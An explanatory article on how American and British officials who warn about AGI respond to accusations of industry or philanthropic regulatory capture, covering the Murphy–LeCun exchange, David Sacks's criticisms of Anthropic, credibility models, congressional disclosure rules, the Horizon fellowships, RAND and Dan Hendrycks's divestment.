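# How Officials Defend AGI Warnings Against Accusations of Capture

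## The accusation of capture and what an answer to it must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Since 2023, some legislators, ministers and government advisers, mostly American and British, have publicly warned that such systems may come soon and could do grave harm. These officials get much of their knowledge of the most advanced AI from frontier labs, the companies that build it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few private foundations fund much of the research on its dangers. Critics therefore often accuse officials who give AGI warnings of regulatory capture, meaning roughly that they serve the companies or the funders instead of the public.

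Officials have tried to answer the charge by disclosing who pays for their staff, citing government tests and intelligence assessments, working through bipartisan commissions, calling on experts without company ties, and backing measures that the labs oppose. Each of these steps lets a listener believe the warning without having to trust a lab or a foundation.

### The exchange of November 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The company said that a group had used its Claude models against technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that it had high confidence the Chinese state sponsored the group. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote the same day, "Guys wake the f up," Common Dreams reported.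 He said AI was "going to destroy us—sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority at once.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Stack, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that Anthropic was putting out "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

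LeCun accused Murphy of believing a source he should have doubted. He did not claim that Murphy had taken money or wanted a job, which would have been an odd charge against someone who attacks AI companies himself. Murphy was relying on lab-derived evidence, which reaches officials only through a lab's own report or with its permission, and outsiders could not check it. The Stack collected complaints from security specialists that Anthropic had left out the technical markers defenders normally use to confirm an attack and look for it on their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to comply in ways he had never managed himself.

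None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated. A month earlier, OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had reported on suspected China-linked groups using AI in their operations. But any doubt about the company's claims also applied to the senator's.

LeCun had an interest of his own, because his employer, Meta, had released open models. Rules against misuse may fall hardest on such models, since anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot recall them. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* adds that he was reportedly preparing to leave the company. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had spent two years on a law about catastrophic AI risk, drew the opposite lesson about industry influence. He wrote that most of the industry, with the exception of Anthropic, was pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules and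 offering nothing in their place.

### What capture means

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the idea of capture to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In the textbook case, firms already in a market support strict licensing requirements because newcomers cannot meet them. Each firm gains enough to have reason to organise, while each member of the public loses too little to bother. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research distinguishes this narrow sense of capture, in which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them, from a broad one that covers any influence of special interests on what the state does.

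*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more strictly. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it through a particular mechanism, of which the paper lists 15. On this definition, a rule that a lab wants is not capture if it serves the public, and neither is a bad rule that no company sought. Showing that Anthropic would gain from regulation, which is about as far as a short post can go, does not establish either condition.

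Two forms of the accusation matter for AGI warnings. Industry capture means officials serve the companies they oversee. Philanthropic capture means officials or advisers serve the priorities of a private foundation that pays for their posts, research or training. The usual American example is the Horizon fellowships, which use foundation money to place technology specialists in government offices. In both forms, the influence can come through money, careers or information.

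Money includes campaign donations, gifts, research grants and salaries for government posts that have no public budget. Career prospects can influence officials as well as actual job moves, since a staffer who hopes to work for a lab in two years has a reason to be agreeable now. Wei and colleagues heard twice about Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Influence through information, which LeCun alleged in Murphy's case, is harder to see. An official who has no other way to learn what a model can do will tend to adopt the lab's view of it, even if they have received no donation and aren't hoping for a job.

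Interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 partly support this ranking. They conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, and did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss and how, came up as an important channel in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Only four experts described donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. These counts reflect what experts had noticed, which may differ from what influenced policy, and donations are easier to hide from outside researchers than talking points are.

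Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured yet. The majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed the danger that Stigler described and LeCun had in mind, rules that shut out competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had no reason to shut out competitors when they had not yet managed to sell their products, an argument that has become weaker since February 2024. A former congressional staffer, however, was closer to LeCun's view, saying that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they need to spend nothing more while competitors have to catch up.

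Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the information channel through the written comments that US agencies invite when they consider a rule. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less technical material than comments from other groups, whereas we would expect more if companies were swamping regulators with it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

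Commenters of every kind cited their own organisation's work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55% of these self-citations. This has some bearing on the charge of philanthropic capture, because nonprofits also put their own research in front of regulators, though Tran and colleagues did not record who funds those nonprofits.

They conclude that companies are unlikely to capture regulators with information through public comments alone. They could not measure whether the citations influenced anyone, and they note that companies can also use lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. Citation counts can also miss the facts that make officials dependent on labs, such as internal test results or details of a security incident, because often only the labs are in a position to cite them. Anthropic's cyberattack report reached Murphy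 without going through any agency's comment file.

### Who makes the charge

The most prominent accuser has been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump as White House "AI czar". On October 14, 2025, a month before LeCun's reply to Murphy, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. California had recently passed SB 53, which requires more transparency from the leading labs, and Anthropic was the only major lab to back it.

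Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that the investor Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and mentioned that his firm had invested in it. Sacks replied by calling Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the criticism to an "AI safety industrial complex". He tied it to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much AI safety work, and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. This comes close to an accusation of philanthropic capture, since it targets a network of advocates rather than a company with something to sell.

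Reuters reported that Sacks left the czar post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science and technology council. He kept making the charge. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development on September 12, Sacks told him to go ahead, since companies like his were the frontier, and to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the labs instead of an approval regime. That month he told CBS News, speaking of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

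At the end of November, Amodei set out a fuller plan with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block training or release. Sacks called it regulatory capture, and this time he gave an economic reason. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying the plan consists of "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and fails for the many small custom models that businesses run.

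The 2025 version of the charge concerned Anthropic's motives, which outsiders cannot inspect, but the 2026 version includes a claim about costs that can be checked by looking at which firms a rule would cover and what they would pay to comply. Sacks more or less conceded this in October 2026, when he objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. "Some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," he wrote, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced. If that is the objection, a higher threshold would answer most of it, whatever Anthropic's motives are. Advocates of stricter rules would not readily agree to a higher threshold, because they have long argued that small models that anyone can download and alter are dangerous in their own way.

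Sacks has a stake in where the line falls. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. He held the post under ethics waivers, which Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called a "sham". The campaign group Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to him, lists the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding startup Replit among Craft's holdings. Startups would bear the fixed costs he describes, so his investments are a reason to check his arithmetic, though not to assume it is wrong.

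Advocates of open models are in a similar position. Techdirt quotes an account of technology executives privately trying to persuade the White House that open models are good for American innovation. Several of their companies make such models or sell hardware to businesses that use them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture for this reason. Their examples include LeCun, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

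Critics on the left want regulation but distrust the companies that ask for it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and also urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large international AI events for 27 known patterns of capture. The justification for capture they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which is Sacks's position rather than Amodei's. The stakes are partly electoral, as Democrats told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that they saw an opening in the industry's closeness to Trump. Representative Ro Khanna said that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe". On the Republican side, Senator Bernie Moreno wrote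 to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". An official who repeats a lab's warning to this Congress therefore faces suspicion from both parties.

Some objections to an AI rule apply no matter who proposes it. Dickinson holds that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest firms in it, and would leave AI to the general law of contract, negligence and fraud. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. It expects at least as much pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers.

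### Why a suspected interest weakens a warning

An invented example makes the effect of suspicion exact. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A source that has examined the system gives a warning. When danger is real, this source warns 90% of the time. Everything then depends on how often it warns when there is no danger, a rate called *f* here. By Bayes' rule,

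P(danger, given the warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*).

If the source profits from alarm and warns 60% of the time even when the system is safe, a warning should raise the senator's belief that the system is dangerous only from 20% to 27%. The same warning, word for word, should raise it to 69% if the source gives false warnings 10% of the time.

If a second official reads the same lab report and repeats the warning, the senator's belief stays at 27%, because the official would have repeated it whether or not the danger was real. The same holds if forty colleagues join in. But if a government laboratory examines the system for itself, with the 90% and 10% rates of the better source, and also finds danger, the senator's belief rises from 27% to 77%. This assumes that the lab and the government testers make their mistakes independently. If the testers borrow the lab's methods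 or see only what it shows them, their finding will raise the senator's belief by less.

The rate *f* is the listener's estimate, which may be unfair. If listeners assign an honest lab an *f* of 60%, they give its warning only 27% credence. The reason for a high *f* doesn't matter. A grant-funded adviser who sincerely believes in the danger, and would warn on almost any evidence, deserves the same discount as an executive who warns for profit. Industry capture and philanthropic capture therefore damage a warning's credibility equally.

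Discounting a warning because of its source can at most cancel the warning's weight, however. A source that would warn whether or not there was danger leaves the senator at 20%, where she began. Even if LeCun was right about everything Anthropic wanted, Murphy should have gone back to what he believed before reading the report, not concluded that AI is safe. The same reasoning applies to accusers. Someone who would allege capture against any proposal to regulate open models tells a listener little by doing so.

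Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out a more general version in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser sees how large a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can send any message about it without penalty. A decision-maker hears the message and chooses a response. The decision-maker wants the response to match the danger, the adviser wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*, and both of them know this. The decision-maker cannot trust an exact figure, because the adviser would always do better by overstating it, so only coarse messages are credible. In their worked case, every level of danger is equally likely beforehand, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen response and the one it wants. An adviser with *b* = 0.1 can then credibly convey only whether the danger lies above or below 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the adviser can convey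 nothing. On this account, a lab with a modest and well-understood bias might still convince officials that a risk is serious, but its precise dates and percentages would deserve little weight.

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that people can learn from a speaker who knows more than they do only if they believe that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to be truthful. Common interests provide that reason. Without them, it can come from a real chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, or something the speaker visibly gives up by making the statement. In November 2025, LeCun denied that Anthropic and the public had a common interest, and the security specialists pointed out that nobody could verify the report.

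### Ways of answering the charge

The simplest useful step these accounts suggest is for an official to disclose the interest. Disclosure tells listeners what kind of source they are dealing with but does not make the source more reliable, so it can lower belief as well as raise it. A senator who cannot tell the 60% source from the 10% source, and thinks each equally likely, should go to 39% on hearing the warning. Full disclosure would move her to 27% if it came from the 60% source and 69% if it came from the 10% source. An official with little to disclose therefore gains, while one whose staff depend on a contested grant may lose, at least at first. Disclosure also does not always prevent attacks, since Sacks attacked Hoffman even though Hoffman had named his investment.

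Replacing the evidence addresses the information channel, and it raises belief the most in the example. The official drops the lab's report, or keeps it as background, and bases the warning on a government test or an intelligence finding. This requires an agency with the skill and access to produce such evidence, and the access usually depends on the labs.

An official can also issue a warning jointly with political opponents. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, signed a letter about the same cyberattack that had alarmed Murphy. A joint statement is more credible than a single one to the extent that the signers have different biases, because they are then less likely to accept the same false alarm. Two signers who share a funder, or who have read only the same lab report, add much less credibility than their party labels suggest.

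Officials can change the speaker by putting forward an unaffiliated expert, someone with no job, equity or contract at a frontier lab. Such an expert may still depend on a foundation for funding, so independence from the labs only partly settles the question of capture. If the expert knows the latest models only from the labs' own publications, the warning still relies on the labs' evidence.

Finally, an official can make a sacrifice, either by making a statement against interest or by backing a measure that the suspected patron opposes. Requiring a sacrifice makes false warnings rarer. Suppose it lowers the chance of a warning when there is no danger from 60% to 10%, but also deters some true warnings, so that the source now warns 70% of the time when the danger is real. A warning would then raise the senator's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 64%. But listeners have to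 agree that the sacrifice is real, and they disagree about the labs' own appeals for regulation. VandeHei and Allen read the requests for limits in November 2026 as companies "begging" to be stopped, against the normal habits of business, and thought that perhaps people should believe them. Sacks read the same requests as support for an expense that would hurt smaller rivals more. A lab's appeal for regulation is a statement against interest only if the regulation would leave the lab worse off. An official who backs a rule that the labs are fighting avoids that particular ambiguity.

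### Judging whether an answer worked

Some of these steps reduce an official's capture and others reduce the appearance of it, and either can exist without the other. An official with no tie to any lab may still look captured because a lab shares her conclusion. Another may have satisfied every ethics rule and still lean towards a future employer. Sacks's waivers settled whether he could lawfully work on AI policy while keeping his investments, but not whether the investments affected his judgment, and they did not stop people from thinking so. Replacing the evidence can make an official less dependent, even if nobody notices. A bipartisan signature can improve appearances while both signers still rely on the same company.

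Success can mean that the practice stopped or answered the accusation, that it persuaded people who had distrusted the source, or that a decision followed. An accusation can stop because the accuser has lost interest, and it can continue after a good answer because it is easy to repeat. A fairer test is often whether the accuser had to change the argument, as Sacks did when he moved from an argument about fear-mongering to one about fixed costs. Persuasion matters most to a warning's practical purpose but is the hardest to observe, since few people announce that they have changed their minds about a source and hardly anyone polls legislators on it. The best available sign is a known sceptic who votes, signs or speaks differently afterwards.

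Decisions are easy to find in the public record, but their causes are hard to establish. California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support, and the loudest accusation of capture came after the law had passed, so a warning can lead to a decision without ending the accusations. An election, an accident or a change of mind in the White House may also cause a decision, regardless of how well an official answered the charge.

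## Disclosing who pays

Disclosure is the easiest answer to an accusation of capture, and American rules already require some of it. Witnesses before House committees sign a form about their finances, and congressional offices must follow ethics rules when someone else pays their staff. These rules were aimed mainly at federal contractors, foreign governments and lobbyists, so a private foundation that pays for work on AI risk falls mostly outside them.

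### What a House witness must reveal

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule covers witnesses who do not speak for a government, and each committee has its own version of the disclosure form. Ramzanali (2025) completed the Energy and Commerce Committee's seven-item version, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*.

| Item | What the witness enters | Would a private foundation's grant appear? |
|---|---|---|
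| 1. Name | Name | No |
| 2. Title | Job title | No |
| 3. Entities represented | An organisation, or "self" | No, though the grantee's name might |
| 4. Government witness | Yes or no (those who answer yes skip items 5 and 6) | No |
| 5. Grants and contracts | Federal grants and contracts, and foreign-government contracts and payments, if they relate to the hearing | No |
| 6. Fiduciary roles | Whether the witness is a director, officer, adviser or agent of any organisation with an interest in the subject | No, though a post at the foundation would count |
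| 7. Curriculum vitae | An attached CV | Only if the witness lists it |

Ramzanali, a director of AI and technology policy, entered "self" in item 3 of the disclosure form and "N/A" in item 5. The form allows both answers, but anyone who wants to find out who employs him and who funds that employer has to start with his CV.

The House Financial Services Committee's Truth in Testimony form warns that knowingly hiding material information is a crime. Gorfine's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) lists an advisory board role with cloud service providers. The House began requiring witnesses to declare fiduciary roles only in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). Later that year 47 Republicans sponsored a resolution to widen the rule again, but LegiScan's *US HR805* (2021) lists it as dead. The resolution's title mentions money from the federal government and foreign sources, so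 it would probably not have covered money from American foundations either.

Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, testified to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023 (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). In April and May, RAND had received $5.5 million for work on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. The rule did not require him to mention either grant. In September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. A witness who held that seat would have to declare it under item 6.

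Witnesses can also avoid item 5 by testifying in a "personal capacity", since they then represent no organisation whose income they must list. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 had done so. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had earlier found the same practice in forms from 2016 to 2018. A House Rules Committee spokesman told POGO that this depended on the wording of the invitation. According to POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, about 77% of nongovernmental witnesses before the Armed Services Committee had no publicly available form.

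Some witnesses disclosed more than they had to. Brookings Institution experts said they spoke only for themselves, but still attached links to the institution's donor lists. A witness on AI could disclose a foundation grant in the same way, and a committee could require it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that committees may set stricter requirements than the House rule. The Armed Services Committee has asked witnesses about money from weapons manufacturers, and in response one witness at a hearing on drone swarms named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. A committee could ask AI witnesses about money from labs and foundations without a vote of the whole House.

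### The Senate, and staff on someone else's payroll

Senate witnesses must normally file their written testimony at least a day ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes no accompanying financial form, and Responsible Statecraft found that the Senate did not require witnesses to disclose conflicts of interest. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified on catastrophic AI risk to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, five months after the first of RAND's two grants. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but nothing in the Senate's rules ensured that he knew about the grant.

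Fellows raise a harder problem than witnesses, because they work inside the office and the public seldom hears from them. Lazzaro (2023) writes in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the agencies. For those assigned to agencies under the act, the federal conflict-of-interest statute bars work on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. Many file financial reports, but the usual form for staff below the senior ranks is confidential.

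Under the House ethics manual, congressional offices should not give a privately paid fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. Senate Rule 41 requires supervisors to report who pays any outside-funded people working for them. Someone who looks up a Senate fellow may therefore find the fellowship organisation, but not the foundation that funds it. The agency statute is limited to financial interests, and a foundation that wants Congress to worry about AI may have no financial interest in the result.

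### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made these arrangements a public issue in October 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first class of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. When the article appeared, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

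Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing plan for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

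Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills that might benefit its backers. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". The funder, Open Philanthropy, was a foundation rather than an AI company, but it had close ties to the industry. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and one of the foundation's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Critics also expected licensing to favour the largest labs and feared that the fellows would promote it.

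Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He called it "misguided" to think that the foundation or its grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy.

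Parts of this defence were easy to check, and one did not hold up well. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed "ideological diversity", so it does not prove that anyone screened out sceptics, but it made the denial look incomplete. Disclosure would have been most useful at this point, but Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from it.

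The following month Zwetsloot gave a fuller account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and Horizon turned away donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. That policy helps against donors who give instructions, but less against donors who only choose which subjects get experts.

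Of the three senators' offices, only Young's addressed how far its fellow was involved in AI policy, saying that the biosecurity fellow had little to do with it. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised his fellow. Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing, and pointed instead to the senator's record of putting consumers before industry.

In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the accusation, along with Stretton's 2023 quotation, and added that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and offices in both parties evidently still thought the free expertise was worth the criticism.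 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips, and his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon again said that it took no policy positions and that its fellows and donors spanned the political spectrum. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the group to donors, counts more than 50 placements.

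On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The foundation said the new name better suited its work with many donors, and that its mission and values had not changed (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Its press release put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The change complicates disclosure, because anyone tracing a fellow's funding now has to know both names.

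Later calls for investigation have focused on foreign money. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) released a letter asking the Justice Department to check whether AI advocacy groups were properly disclosing money linked to adversarial governments. Suspicion of effective altruist influence has also extended to conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who now campaigns for careful AI regulation, might be the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists started. The House form still had no question about foundation grants in September 2025, nearly two years after the Horizon story.

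### RAND and President Biden's order

RAND faced a similar charge over a larger decision. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. The Washington Examiner later quoted Matheny as telling an internal meeting shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

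RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, had already said in October that the Open Philanthropy grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations, and that "strict guidelines" kept any funder from influencing its analysis or results. RAND had also reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

This may all be true, but the main worry is that a foundation doesn't need to influence an analyst's conclusions if it can pick an analyst who already holds them. Open Philanthropy let Matheny spend both grants at his discretion, so it was not dictating projects, but it had chosen a man whose views it knew well. It had earlier paid for almost all of the Georgetown think tank he founded. But Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, and the administration might have listened to them without any grant. A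 chief executive talking to his own staff also has some reason to make the institute sound influential.

RAND's secrecy hurt it more than the grants alone had to. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another foundation's network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". Hiday said this was because the proposal was not final. Draft proposals are common in Washington, but the request for secrecy made this one look furtive once a reporter had the email.

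In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a government AI safety institute. They complained that the agency planned to fund outside research without an open competition, and they questioned the quality of some AI safety research. A list of donors would not have addressed their concern, which was how the government chose its experts.

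### What experiments show about disclosure

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosure affects advisers in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers did not know it, the average suggestion rose to $20.16. When the guessers did know, it rose to $24.16. The guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they were less accurate than guessers who had not been told.

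Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned about a conflict of interest, and that they exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. Either could happen in AI policy. A think tank that lists its donors in every report may feel it has done its duty and become less careful about the probabilities it gives. But the advisers in the experiment gained directly from each inflated number and had no reputation to protect, whereas RAND has to protect its reputation because it goes back to the same committees year after year.

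*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors trusted drug trials less when a drug company had funded them. The researchers sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 responded. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. Compared with naming no funder, naming a company lowered the odds of a better rating for rigour by 37% and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 32%. Compared with naming the NIH, it lowered the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 48%. The effect was about the same regardless of how rigorous the trial was.

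This result is discouraging for an official with a sound warning. Naming the funder made doctors more cautious in general but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. Their caution may be a reasonable rule of thumb, since company trials do tend to favour the company's drug, but it means a careful analysis loses as much credibility as a careless one.

Newer work comes closer to policy advice. Carey Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, gave Canadian civil servants summaries of policy research and randomly changed which institution was named as the source. The civil servants found the research more credible under a university's name than under a think tank's or an advocacy group's, whatever the content. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Values in Environmental Research*, asked members of the public to judge a scientist who openly stated his values. Stating them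 could lower his credibility, but the effect depended on whether readers shared his values and whether his conclusion went against them. This matters for philanthropic capture, where the suspected bias is usually a conviction. An adviser who discloses money from an effective altruist foundation may gain credibility from the disclosure when saying that a particular AI risk is small, but probably won't when giving an AGI warning.

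### Whether it helps to disclose first

Public relations advisers often recommend that people reveal damaging facts before a reporter does. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors judged a defendant less likely to be guilty when his own lawyer, rather than the prosecutor, first brought up his earlier convictions. In later experiments by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams (2003), the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic, and many opponents in AI policy are ready to do the same.

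Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) found that journalists considered a spokesperson more credible for being the first to disclose a crisis, but also became more interested in the story. An official who announces that a foundation pays for her AI adviser might therefore seem more honest but also draw more coverage of the funding.

The Horizon case does not settle the matter, because Horizon had already listed many of its fellows' placements on its website, where Politico found them. An Open Philanthropy web page also said that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Yet Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, told Politico that the network was "all kind of hidden", and Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly". The article was news to people who had never visited the website.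 A senator who mentions the arrangement when she introduces a bill reaches the people about to judge it, which a list of fellows on a nonprofit's site does not.

The claim that early disclosure works better is plausible but unproven for AGI warnings. The courtroom experiments support it under some conditions, but Sacks's attack on Hoffman suggests that disclosure may not stop a determined critic. Early disclosure does keep critics from arguing that the official had something to hide, an argument that caused much of the damage in the Horizon and RAND stories.

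### Giving up the interest

The alternative to disclosing a conflict of interest is removing it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk. The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup selling AI safety tools, and critics pointed out that the company might profit from the audits. In July 2024 he gave up his equity. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to divest as well.

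Selling his stake in Gray Swan answered the specific charge in a way that disclosure could not have, because he would no longer gain when the company's sales rose. The sale also cost him something, though it is hard to say how much a stake in such a young company was worth. Because he sold after the criticism began, opponents could still ask why he had held the stake while promoting the bill.

Hendrycks still had other ties. He advised Elon Musk's company xAI for a salary of one dollar and no equity, and his centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Selling his shares changed neither the grant nor his beliefs. The legislature passed SB 1047 that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. The divestment had removed a distraction, but it did not address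 Newsom's objection.

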